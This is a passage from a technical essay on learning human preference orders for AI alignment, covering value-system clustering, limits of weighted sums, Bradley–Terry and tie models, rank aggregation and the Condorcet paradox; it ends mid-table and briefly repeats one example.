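The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues needs two kinds of pairwise comparison from each person. One kind concerns a single value, such as which of two routes is more comfortable. The other concerns her overall preference. Both allow ties, and people don't have to judge the same pairs. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. A neural network takes an outcome's features and produces one score per value. Training fits these scores to the single-value comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model.
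2. Each group of people has its own weights. Training fits the weighted sum of the scores to the group's overall comparisons, again with the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The algorithm moves each person to the group whose weighted sum disagrees least with her choices.
4. It adjusts the scores and weights to suit the new groups, then repeats steps 3 and 4. If the scores match the single-value comparisons less well than they once did, the penalty for those errors rises.
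5. Because this cycle can get stuck on a poor grouping, an outer loop keeps several candidate solutions and makes random changes to them, such as adding or removing a group.

Three measures describe the result. Coherence is the share of single-value comparisons that the scores reproduce, averaged over people and then over values. Representativeness is the share of a person's overall choices that their group's value system reproduces, averaged over people. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar value systems disagree, so it is low when two groups have nearly the same value system.

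The first aim is to maximize coherence. Among the most coherent scores, the best grouping has the highest ratio of conciseness to the share of choices it gets wrong.

### The Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times, for a total of 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

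The researchers generated the single-value comparisons by rule, without asking passengers about these values. A faster route was always more time-efficient, and a cheaper one more cost-efficient. A route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In 28% of cases neither route was better on both, and the rules did not constrain how the network scored comfort. The method reached perfect coherence, which shows only that the network learned the rules and is not evidence that passengers agree on what comfort means.

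With everyone in one group, the model reproduced 80.7% of choices and put practically all the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it took advantage of the 28% of cases where comfort was open. Two groups had the best ratio but reproduced only 81.5% of choices, so the researchers preferred three:

| Group | Average number of people | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
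|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The three groups reproduced 84.5% of choices, with a conciseness of 0.43. The survey also recorded why people were travelling, which the algorithm did not use. In the time group, 23% were on business, compared with 9% of all passengers. In the cost group, 16% were on shopping trips, compared with 8% overall, and people had lower incomes and less access to a car. These differences are the best evidence that the groups reflect something real about the passengers. However, the researchers' limit determined the number of groups, because the algorithm always used as many as they allowed, from two to twelve.

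An ordinary reward model, fitted to all the passengers' choices without reference to values, reproduced 96.4% of those choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the passengers' utilities are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, and they accept lower accuracy in exchange for an explanation. Overfitting may account for part of the ordinary model's higher accuracy. No two passengers judged the same pair of routes, so a flexible model can fit passengers with opposite tastes without having to rank any pair both ways. The paper describes no test on choices held back from training.

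### A compromise that no weights choose

A weighted sum also rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose three answers have these scores for honesty and kindness:

| | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the weight on honesty is w, X gets w, Y gets 1 − w and Z gets 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so Z never comes first. But a person may well prefer Z, since it is the only answer that doesn't fail completely on one of the values, and anyone who judges an answer by its worst score will choose it.

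Different scores could solve this problem for one person. The two orders only place Z between X and Y on both values, so Z could score 0.6 on each, which would rank it first when the weights are equal.

But the members of a society share one set of scores in this model. Suppose one person thinks the compromise is the best of the three answers, and another thinks it is the worst. No shared scores can represent both. To see why, let Z's scores be a and b. Its weighted sum is at most the larger weight times (a + b), and at least the smaller weight times (a + b). The weighted sums of X and Y are simply the two weights. So Z can come first only if a + b is more than 1, and last only if a + b is less than 1. (Setting the highest and lowest scores on each value to 1 and 0 loses nothing, because the weights can absorb the change.)

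Tests on simulated people can miss this limitation. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of a society to sequences of actions. Its algorithm reproduced 96.8% of simulated preferences in a firefighting task and 90.8% in a driving task. But every simulated person ranked behaviour by a weighted sum, so none of them could prefer a compromise like Z. The researchers leave non-linear value systems for future work.

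### Equal weights on unequal scales

The second problem is that the result can depend on arbitrary features of the scores. With equal weights, outcome A with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 beats outcome B with scores of 0.5 and 0.5, by 0.55 to 0.50. If B's score on the second value is 0.8 instead, the order on that value is unchanged, but B wins by 0.65 to 0.55. Saying that both values count equally therefore has no definite meaning until something fixes the spacing of the scores.

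Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found a similar example for learning. One value ranks X ≻ Z ≻ Y, the other ranks Y ≻ Z ≻ X, and a person's overall order is X ≻ Y ≻ Z. If X and Y have the same scores as above and Z scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the person's order. If Z instead scores 0.3 on the first value and 0.7 on the second, no weights work, because ranking X above Y requires the first weight to be larger than the second, while ranking Y above Z requires it to be smaller.

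For this reason, their method learns the scores and weights together. When they fixed the scores before fitting a single set of weights to the train data, the model reproduced only 75.0% of choices instead of 80.7%. Coherence was perfect both times, so both sets of scores fit the single-value comparisons equally well. The comfort score in the joint method therefore depends partly on the choices it is supposed to explain.

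### Asking how much more aligned

In a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, the same group collects more information about the scores. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a weighted sum depends on the units of measurement. In their example, a traveller gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability:

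| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City route | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway route | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She prefers the motorway. But if we measured efficiency in units half as large, its scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and she would appear to prefer the city route.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues solve this by asking experts how much more one outcome is aligned with a value than another, on a scale from 0 to 1. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, which normally turns a difference in scores into the probability of a choice, as an exact measure of that difference. They prove that if the experts' answers are exact and a chain of comparisons connects all the outcomes, the learned scores match the true ones up to an added constant.

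They also prove that two sets of scores give the same overall order under every weighting if they differ only by a constant for each value and one positive multiplier shared by all the values. The shared multiplier matters because the researchers suggest ratings, for example from 1 to 5, as an easier substitute for exact answers, and one step on a kindness scale may not be worth the same as one step on an honesty scale. Different weights could correct for this and still reproduce a person's choices, but the weights would no longer show how much she cares about each value.

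Even with correct scores, a developer may not be able to recover the weights. The researchers tested this on simulated agents that acted on known weights. In a firefighting task with two values, the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002. In a route-choice task based on Shanghai's roads, one agent had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimated weights still predicted the same routes as the true ones and ranked 95% of randomly chosen pairs correctly.

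The error arose because fuel consumption and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can explain the same behaviour. An agent with no concern for sustainability therefore appeared to give it 15% of the weight. The weights of the Swiss passengers could be misleading in the same way if, for example, faster routes in the survey also tended to have fewer changes.

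### When adding scores is justified

The theory of additive conjoint measurement gives conditions under which a person's overall order justifies adding scores. It describes each outcome by its levels on several values and derives the scores from how she trades one value against another.

The main condition is independence. If two outcomes have the same level on some of the values, changing that shared level must not change how the two outcomes rank. A rater would violate this condition if she preferred a warm tone to a neutral one in correct answers, but a neutral tone in wrong answers because warmth makes an error more convincing. A sum could not represent her ranking, because warmth would have to raise the score of correct answers and lower the score of wrong ones.

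Debreu proved the central theorem in 1960. Suppose at least three values affect a person's order, their levels vary continuously, and her order over all combinations of levels is complete, transitive and continuous. Then a sum of scores, one for each value, can represent her order exactly when independence holds for every subset of the values.

With only two values, independence is not enough. Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave a further condition in 1964, known as double cancellation. For levels a, b and c of the first value and p, q and r of the second:

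if (a, q) ≽ (b, p) and (b, r) ≽ (c, q), then (a, r) ≽ (c, p).

Any sum of scores satisfies this, because adding the two inequalities cancels b and q. Both theorems assume a rich supply of combinations. For a finite set of answers, independence and double cancellation may not be enough, and longer conditions of the same kind are then needed.

When a sum exists under these theorems, its scores are fixed except for an added constant for each value and one multiplier shared by all the values, as in the result of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. These adjustments don't include the change from 0.5 to 0.8 above, which would misstate how much of one value the person would give up for the other.

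However, the theorems give each person her own scores. A shared grounding with individual weights also requires that people's scores for the same value differ only by a multiplier and a constant. The two people who disagreed about the compromise could each satisfy independence and double cancellation, but their scores would be spaced differently. To model both, a developer would have to give up either the shared scores or the weighted sum.

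### Ranking only where every order agrees

A developer who can't justify any weights can still use the agreement between the orders. The rule is to rank x at least as good as y only if every order in the family does. For the rater who considers helpfulness and honesty, it gives these results:

- A is above D, because it is more helpful and equally honest.
- B and C are above D, because they are better on both values.
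- B and C are tied, because they are tied on both values.
- A is not ranked against B or C, because it is more helpful but less honest.

The combined ranking is always a preorder. Every order ranks an outcome at least as good as itself, so the combined ranking does too. If every order has x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then every order also has x ≽ z because each is transitive, so the combined ranking is transitive. But it is incomplete whenever one order ranks x strictly above y and another ranks y strictly above x.

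This may explain some of the gaps in people's preferences. Let C⁺ be a version of C that is slightly more helpful and just as honest. It ranks above C, but it is still less helpful and more honest than A, so neither C nor C⁺ is ranked against A. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and here it comes from two complete orders with no rule for trading one value off against the other.

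For any given scores, the rule ranks x at least as high as y exactly when x's weighted total is at least as high as y's under every set of positive weights. If x scores at least as high on every value, its total cannot be lower than y's. If y scores higher on even one value, a large enough weight on that value gives y the higher total.

A developer can rank more pairs by defending a range of weights. For example, the outcome with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 beats the one with 0.5 and 0.5 whenever the first value's weight is above 3/7. If everyone agrees that the first value deserves at least half the weight, the developer can rank this pair without choosing an exact weight. The developer must still justify the spacing between scores, which the unanimity rule does not require.

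Conversely, every preorder can be represented by a set of utility functions, with x ≽ y exactly when every function gives x at least as much as y. This is called a multi-utility representation. One such set has a function u_z for each outcome z, where u_z(x) is 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≽ y, transitivity guarantees that every function gives x at least as much as y. If x ≽ y fails, u_y gives 1 to y and 0 to x.

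Dubra and colleagues' set of utility functions is the version of this result for gambles, which also requires the independence and continuity axioms.

The functions in such a set need not correspond to anything the person values. If the rater's honesty order were B ~ C ≻ A ≻ D instead of B ~ C ≻ A ~ D, her combined ranking would be the same. So even someone who knew the whole combined ranking couldn't work out the separate orders that produced it.

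The main drawback of unanimity is that it may rank very few pairs. If m values ranked outcomes independently, at random and without ties, they would all agree on a given pair with probability 2/2ᵐ, which is 25% for three values and about 0.2% for ten. Real values are often positively correlated, as fuel use and travel time were in the Shanghai simulation, so they should agree more often.

### Agreement among people

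The orders in the family can also belong to different people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects. Ideal social alignment would require a complete social ranking of the relevant choices.

Economists often describe such a ranking with a social welfare function. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's utility, and the Rawlsian version uses only the utility of the worst-off person. These are the weighted sum and the worst-score rule applied to people instead of values. Both require utilities that can be compared between people. Korinek and Balwit regard ideal social alignment as a benchmark that is unattainable in practice. They cite Kenneth Arrow's result that no general method, other than letting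 one person dictate, turns individual preferences into complete and rational social ones.

Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering of the choices on which people generally agree. A society may agree that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about B and C. An AI system is socially aligned if its choices correspond to this ordering, and it violates social alignment if they contradict it. This resembles the repaired condition for agreement between a human's and a machine's orders, since the system must respect strict preferences and is otherwise unconstrained. But Korinek and Balwit don't think operators should make every unranked choice. Some, such as how to design a new product, may properly be a matter of freedom, but others are contentious and need political institutions to settle them.

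Strict unanimity would give every person a veto. Korinek and Balwit say that an AI system that creates a great deal of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. If a single displaced worker disagreed, a unanimity ordering could not rank that system above the status quo.

They suggest relaxing the standard to near-universal agreement, which would cover judgements such as that saving lives is desirable. But the relaxed relation may not be transitive. Under a 90% standard, 90% of people may prefer x to y and 90% may prefer y to z, while only 80% prefer x to z. With ten outcomes, preferences that each have 90% support can form a cycle. A developer who relaxes unanimity therefore has to check that the agreed preferences still form an ordering.

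Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less. Under strict unanimity, a group can't agree on more as it grows, because a new member can remove an "at least as good as" judgement from the shared ranking but can't add one.

Sorting people into a few groups, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, may not help much. In the Swiss study, any two of the three value systems disagreed on at least 43% of the survey's pairs of routes, on average. When three orders without ties don't all agree on a pair, one order disagrees with the other two, so the pair counts toward two of the three disagreement rates. All three value systems therefore agreed on at most 36% of the pairs. Surveys of this kind usually offer choices that involve a trade-off, so agreement on everyday choices may be higher.

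Korinek and Balwit say that rights are a common way for a society to record what it does agree on. For example, the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right of access to information and a right to be forgotten. An AI system that ignored those rights would contradict the partial ordering, but many other design choices would remain unranked.

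## Estimating a single order from pairwise comparisons

Whether a developer wants one order or a whole family, each order has to come from a record of people's choices, and people don't always choose the same way twice. Suppose a rater sees three answers to a new prompt, two at a time, and judges each pair on ten separate occasions:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 8, B wins 2 |
| B and C | B wins 7, C wins 3 |
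| A and C | A wins 9, C wins 1 |

No ranking agrees with all thirty choices. Even A ≻ B ≻ C, the obvious candidate, contradicts six of them. Most methods account for those six by modeling the rater as having a fixed score for each answer and choosing with some randomness.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer x a score s(x). The probability that the rater chooses x over y is

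P(x over y) = exp(s(x)) / (exp(s(x)) + exp(s(y))).

The odds of choosing x over y are then exp(s(x) − s(y)), so the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the scores. Equal scores give x a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each pair contributes

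P(x over y)^w(x,y) × P(y over x)^w(y,x),

where w(x,y) is the number of times x won. The usual estimate is the set of scores that makes the product over all pairs as large as possible. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that these scores make each item's expected number of wins equal to its actual number.

In the example, the log-odds are ln(8/2) = 1.39 for A over B and ln(7/3) = 0.85 for B over C. If scores explain the choices, the log-odds for A over C should be the sum of the unrounded values, 2.23. The observed value is ln(9/1) = 2.20, so one set of scores fits well. With C's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.84 for B and 2.22 for A. They predict 7.98 wins for A over B, 6.98 for B over C and 9.02 for A over C.

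C's score is 0 only by convention, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the scores, however, would raise A's chance against B from 80% to 94%, so *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) incorrectly describes the reward as scale-free. The model therefore uses the rater's inconsistency to estimate the spacing between answers, which a weak order doesn't contain.

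### When no finite scores exist

If a rater is perfectly consistent, the model cannot estimate how far apart the scores are. If A had won all twenty of its comparisons, raising A's score would always make those results more likely, so no finite score would be best.

The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite scores exist, and are unique once one of them is fixed, exactly when the items cannot be split into two groups with no win by the second group over the first. Such a split includes the case where nobody compared the two groups. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from x to y if x beat y at least once. It must be possible to get from any item to any other by following arrows.

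A developer can plan which pairs to compare, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that nobody can check Ford's condition until the comparisons are done. An answer with a 90% chance of beating another in each comparison will win all of ten comparisons 35% of the time.

Butler and Whelan show that, when the condition fails, the fitted probability that x beats y is 1 if arrows lead from x to y but not back. If no arrows lead either way, every probability fits equally well. Suppose A always beats B and C, and nobody compares B with C. The data rank A above B and C but don't rank B against C, so they support only a preorder.

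Statisticians can keep the scores finite by penalising large ones, but the gap between two answers' scores then depends partly on the penalty. A simple version adds extra wins to both answers. If one answer wins all ten comparisons, adding half a win to each gives a gap of ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04, while adding a full win to each gives ln(11/1) = 2.40.

RLHF data would fail Ford's condition if each answer's score were a separate parameter. Whitfill and Slocum observe that preference datasets typically compare any two answers only once, so one answer has won every comparison between them. A reward model avoids this problem by computing all scores from the text with the same parameters, so choices about one pair constrain the scores of other answers.

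A single order over answers to different prompts is hard to estimate, because raters compare only answers to the same prompt. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, warns that if two studies have no item in common, we can't infer from them how the items in one relate to those in the other.

### Thurstone's variant

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927. Each time the rater looks at an answer, she forms an impression equal to its score plus random noise, and she picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of choosing x over y is Φ(s(x) − s(y)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and scores are measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two noise terms.

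In these units, an 80% chance corresponds to a gap of 0.84 and a 70% chance to a gap of 0.52. Adding the gaps gives a 91% chance that A beats C, compared with 90% under Bradley–Terry. That difference is too small to detect with thirty choices. The models differ more for lopsided pairs. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C beats A 1.2% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 0.5% under Thurstone's model.

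Thurstone's general form also lets the noise in two answers be correlated, which makes similar answers easier to compare. This can explain a pattern from the discussion of completeness, in which raters nearly always pick C⁺, a slightly improved C, over C but split evenly when comparing B with either version. Suppose B and C have equal scores, and the noise in comparing C⁺ with C is a tenth as large as the noise in comparing either with B. If raters pick C⁺ over C 95% of the time, they then pick C⁺ over B only 57% of the time.

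### A table that the scores don't fit

Now suppose A beats C only 5 times out of 10, with the other results unchanged. The observed log-odds for A over C are 0, but the other two pairs still imply 2.23. The best scores are 0.69 for A, 0.14 for B and 0 for C:

| Pair | Recorded wins out of 10 | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 6.3 |
| B over C | 7 | 5.3 |
| A over C | 5 | 6.7 |

The model matches every answer's total wins exactly (13 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C), but its prediction for each pair is off by 1.7 wins. A developer who looks only at the scores sees an unremarkable ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C. The misfit is visible only in the results for individual pairs, and even there it could be due to chance, since a standard test gives about a 6% probability of a misfit at least this large if the model is true.

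### Reading strength from frequency

A weak order doesn't specify how often a person will choose the better of two answers. The Bradley–Terry model adds the assumptions that her judgements are independent and that she chooses the better answer more often when the difference between the two is larger.

The choices may not be independent if the rater remembers her previous replies. If she repeats her first answer, the ten records contain only one judgement, and the estimate looks more precise than it is. Even with ten independent choices, the estimated gap of 1.39 between A and B has a large standard error of 0.79. A hundred independent choices at the same ratio would reduce it to 0.25.

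The assumption about strength is a bigger problem, as Whitfill and Slocum's example of the corrected spelling mistake showed. Suppose A′ is a copy of A with the recipient's name misspelled, and the rater picks A over A′ 99 times out of 100. The model puts A and A′ 4.6 apart, about twice the distance between A and C in the first table, even if she considers the misspelling trivial. If A′ instead contained a serious factual error that she couldn't detect, the gap would be near zero.

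The scores give some indication of preference strength, because large differences are often easier to see. *ResponseRank* (2025) found on synthetic data that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models consistently learned some information about strength. It describes this information as indirect and potentially weak or noisy, and does better by adding other signals, such as how long people take to respond.

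Whitfill and Slocum compared learned scores with the amounts that labelers said they would pay for the better answer. On held-out data, a model trained on such amounts had a squared error 56% lower than a Bradley–Terry model trained only on choices. This suggests that the amounts contain information that the choices don't, although the comparison favours the first model because it was trained to predict amounts of money.

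### Why ties are hard to recover

Suppose a rater is indifferent between two answers and picks at random because the form doesn't allow ties. If these are the only two items, their fitted scores are equal only when each wins equally often. This happens 25% of the time with 10 choices, 8% with 100 and 2.5% with 1,000. More data bring the scores closer together but make an exact tie less likely, so in practice the model nearly always returns a linear order.

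A developer could treat two outcomes as tied when their scores differ by less than some cutoff, but these ties may not be transitive, as in Luce's semiorder. Ties based on statistical significance have the same problem, and they also disappear as more data are collected.

An even split doesn't prove indifference either. Five choices for B and five for C could come from a rater who values both equally, one who is guessing, or one who prefers B on some days and C on others. If the choices come from several people, half may firmly prefer B and the other half C.

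Cattelan's main example contains a clear case. A study asked 303 students in Vienna to compare six universities for a semester abroad, and let them reply that they had no preference:

| Pair | Chose the first | No preference | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Gallen and Barcelona | 144 | 25 | 134 |
| Milan and Barcelona | 104 | 67 | 132 |

St. Gallen and Barcelona came out almost level, with practically identical fitted scores, but 92% of the students preferred one or the other. The result for Milan and Barcelona was less even, yet more than twice as many students had no preference between those two as between St. Gallen and Barcelona, a difference that a forced-choice form would have hidden.

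### Davidson's model and its use in EigenBench

When the form allows ties, the simplest treatment counts each one as half a win for both sides. Butler and Whelan say that this can work well for estimating scores, but it doesn't give the probability of a tie. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a model in 1970 that does. Write π(x) for exp(s(x)), and let

D = π(x) + π(y) + ν√(π(x)π(y)).

The probabilities are then:

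- x wins: π(x)/D
- y wins: π(y)/D
- tie: ν√(π(x)π(y))/D

The number ν, which is at least 0, measures how readily the rater declares a tie. Among comparisons that don't end in a tie, the model gives the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry. For a given ν, ties are most common when the scores are equal. If ν is 1, two answers with equal scores tie a third of the time, and when x is four times as likely to win as y, the chances are 57% for x, 14% for y and 29% for a tie.

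*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) uses a version of this model to measure how well language models follow a "constitution", a written set of values such as kindness. The judges are also language models. Each judge reads two models' responses to the same scenario and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each has its own tie parameter and its own way of weighing the underlying traits, so the fit gives a separate order of the models for each judge. In a test with 20 historical personas, the tie parameters ranged from 1.15 to 1.62, so two equally rated candidates would tie between 37% and 45% of the time.

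Many of these ties come from inconsistent judgements rather than indifference. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and if it prefers a different response when the order is reversed, Chang and colleagues record both verdicts as ties. This prevents a preference for the first position from counting as a preference for a response, but it treats an unreliable judgement like a considered tie. Ties were also frequent under a constitution about deep ecology because fewer of the scenarios were relevant to it.

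Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three datasets in which users compared answers from two anonymous chatbots. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws. Standard rating systems respond to a draw by moving the two chatbots' ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues left the ratings unchanged after draws, predictions improved by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though the test still included draws. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random did not produce this improvement.

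Draws had little connection with how close the two models' ratings were, although Davidson's model predicts more draws between closely rated models. They were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Users judged individual answers, and two models of very different ability can both correctly name the capital of France. A draw is therefore good evidence that the two answers deserve equal scores, but poor evidence that the two models do.

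### Feedback that says how much better

On some forms, raters mark whether an answer is slightly or significantly better. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common ways of using these grades in a Bradley–Terry model. One adds a margin, so that training pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The other replaces the certain label "x won" with a probability. A label of 75% pulls the gap between the scores towards 1.10, and a label of 95% pulls it towards 2.94. Developers generally choose these margins and probabilities by hand.

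*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer, and that a tie means 50% would. If the labels are right on average, their finer detail reduces the noise in training. However, annotators following this instruction report how many people would prefer an answer instead of how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a correctly spelled answer to a misspelled one, so an annotator who thinks it is only slightly better has to choose a stronger label.

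Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model, not people, to generate the labels for their experiments. With five grades instead of two, a small Llama model's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 76.7% to 81.0%, and a small Gemma model's from 82.4% to 85.8%. The effect of adding ties was less clear. They report that a moderate share of tied examples helps, but accuracy on the separate benchmark rose and fell as the share increased from 0% to 75%. When all the examples were ties, accuracy collapsed, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

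Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their model takes the difference between two scores, adds noise, and outputs the grade whose interval contains the result. The middle interval, around zero, means "about equal". The model is similar to a semiorder, but with noise and several thresholds instead of one. Ford's problem also occurs here. If some set of scores and thresholds puts every training example in its correct interval, scaling them all up keeps improving the fit, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds.

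On 448 test examples with seven grades, their method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results from fitting thresholds to an already trained reward model were 16.1% and 48.7%. The method improved the ranking of answers less consistently, with their preferred version having the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of benchmark, training data and base model. They also report that its average error margin was 87% smaller than with ordinary Bradley–Terry, but the penalty encourages a smaller scale of scores, which may explain some of the reduction.

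### The order that contradicts the fewest choices

A developer can also skip scores and look for the weak order that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. This method doesn't need a theory of why people are inconsistent, and it can disagree with Bradley–Terry. Suppose A wins 6 out of 10 against B and 6 out of 10 against C, while B wins all 10 against C. Bradley–Terry ranks B first because B has the most wins overall, but among orders without ties, the one that contradicts the fewest choices ranks A first, then B, then C.

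When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks items by total wins, so B comes first with 14, ahead of A with 12. The fitted model gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although A won 60% of their comparisons. The order A ≻ B ≻ C contradicts 8 choices, and B ≻ A ≻ C contradicts 10. Under Bradley–Terry, B's wins in all 10 comparisons with C count as evidence that B is very good. If B won those comparisons only because C contained an obvious misspelling, A ≻ B ≻ C is the more sensible order.

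This method doesn't recover ties from forced choices either. Hudry (2012), in *On the computation of median linear orders, of median complete preorders*, proves that at least one of the weak orders with the fewest disagreements is always a linear order. He counts a reversed choice as one disagreement and a tie as half. Any tied group can be replaced by a strict ranking of its members or by the reverse of that ranking. Each choice within the group contradicts exactly one of these two rankings, so on average they have as many disagreements as the tie. At least one of them therefore has no more disagreements than the tie.

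To get ties, the developer needs a different measure of distance. The optimal bucket order problem is to find the weak order closest to the observed shares of comparisons that each item won against each other item. A strict ranking of two items counts as shares of 1 and 0, and a tie counts as one half each. For a single pair, a tie is closer whenever the winner's share is below 75%. For the first table in this section, the closest order is A ≻ B ~ C, because a share of 7 out of 10 is closer to one half than to 1. For the altered table, the closest order ties all three answers, even though A beat B 8 times out of 10. Minimising contradictions gives A ≻ B ≻ C for both tables, so the ties come from the 75% rule as much as from the rater's choices.

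A computer can find the best order of four items by checking all 75 weak orders, but 20 items have more than 10²¹. Hudry shows that the problem is NP-hard even when the data consist of four complete rankings, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) reports that the problem is also NP-hard for bucket orders and lists several approximate methods. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) gives an exact integer-programming formulation that also lets the user fix the number of tied groups in advance.

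Ranking items by total wins is a simple way to approximate the best linear order. *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) cites a proof that, when the data cover every pair equally, this ranking contradicts at most five times as many choices as the best order does. Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking on such data, so the guarantee applies to it too.

In RLHF, the main obstacle is probably that an order over the rated answers doesn't rank new ones, whereas a reward model can score any text. Computing time is probably a smaller obstacle, since each prompt usually has only a few rated answers. The method in *Learning to Order Things* (2011) partly solves the problem of new answers. It learns a function that compares any two items, then searches for the order that agrees with it best. But that search is also NP-complete, and a language model in training keeps producing new answers to rank.

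### How many comparisons are enough

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, but finding the order doesn't require comparing every pair. If every reply is correct and transitive, and ties are allowed, a standard sorting method finds the weak order from far fewer comparisons by using transitivity to infer the rest.

Noisy replies cost much more. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound for n items with at least L comparisons per pair. If κ is the odds that the strongest item beats the weakest, then finite scores exist with probability at least

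1 − n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L.

The table uses κ = 9, so the strongest item beats the weakest 90% of the time, and asks for a 95% guarantee:

| Items | Pairs | Comparisons for sorting, at most | Comparisons per pair under the bound | Total under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 53 | 318 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 72 | 3,240 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 116 | 574,200 |

The bound is very conservative because it requires every item to beat every other item at least once. Ford's condition requires only a chain of wins from each item to every other, and the chain can pass through intermediate items.

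The choice of pairs also affects how precise the estimates are. Suppose a developer has ten answers of similar quality and can collect ten comparisons on each of nine pairs. If the developer compares each answer with the next in a chain, the estimated gap between the first and last answers has a standard error of about 1.9. If the developer instead compares one answer with each of the other nine, no gap has a standard error above 0.9.

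Near-ties take many comparisons to resolve under any design. If a rater picks B over C 55% of the time, detecting the preference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes nearly 800 direct comparisons. With ten comparisons, B fails to win a majority about half the time.

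## When pooled comparisons come from several orders

The Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single order. But developers usually pool choices from many people, and a pool can be inconsistent even if nobody in it is. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers like this:

- Group 1: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Group 2: B ≻ C ≻ A
- Group 3: C ≻ A ≻ B

Suppose three equal groups rank answers A, B and C. From best to worst, group 1 ranks them A, B, C, group 2 ranks them B, C, A, and group 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is transitive, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This cycle in majority preference is called the Condorcet paradox. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that no Bradley–Terry scores can represent some populations. Each answer here wins half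 of its comparisons overall, so the fitted model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

A developer with hundreds of choices per pair would notice the gap between 50% and 67%, but a developer with one choice per pair could not. If a different randomly chosen person judges each of the three pairs, the results form a cycle only a third of the time. Otherwise they form a ranking, and each answer is equally likely to come first.

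### Populations that look the same in pairs

Some divided populations leave no trace in pairwise data, however many choices the developer collects. All four populations below split evenly on every pair:

| Population | Picks for best of three (A, B, C) | Same person reverses a choice when asked again | Uses a "tie" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank A ≻ B ≻ C, half C ≻ B ≻ A | 50%, 0%, 50% | never | never |
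| Each of the six rankings has an equal share of people | 33% each | never | never |
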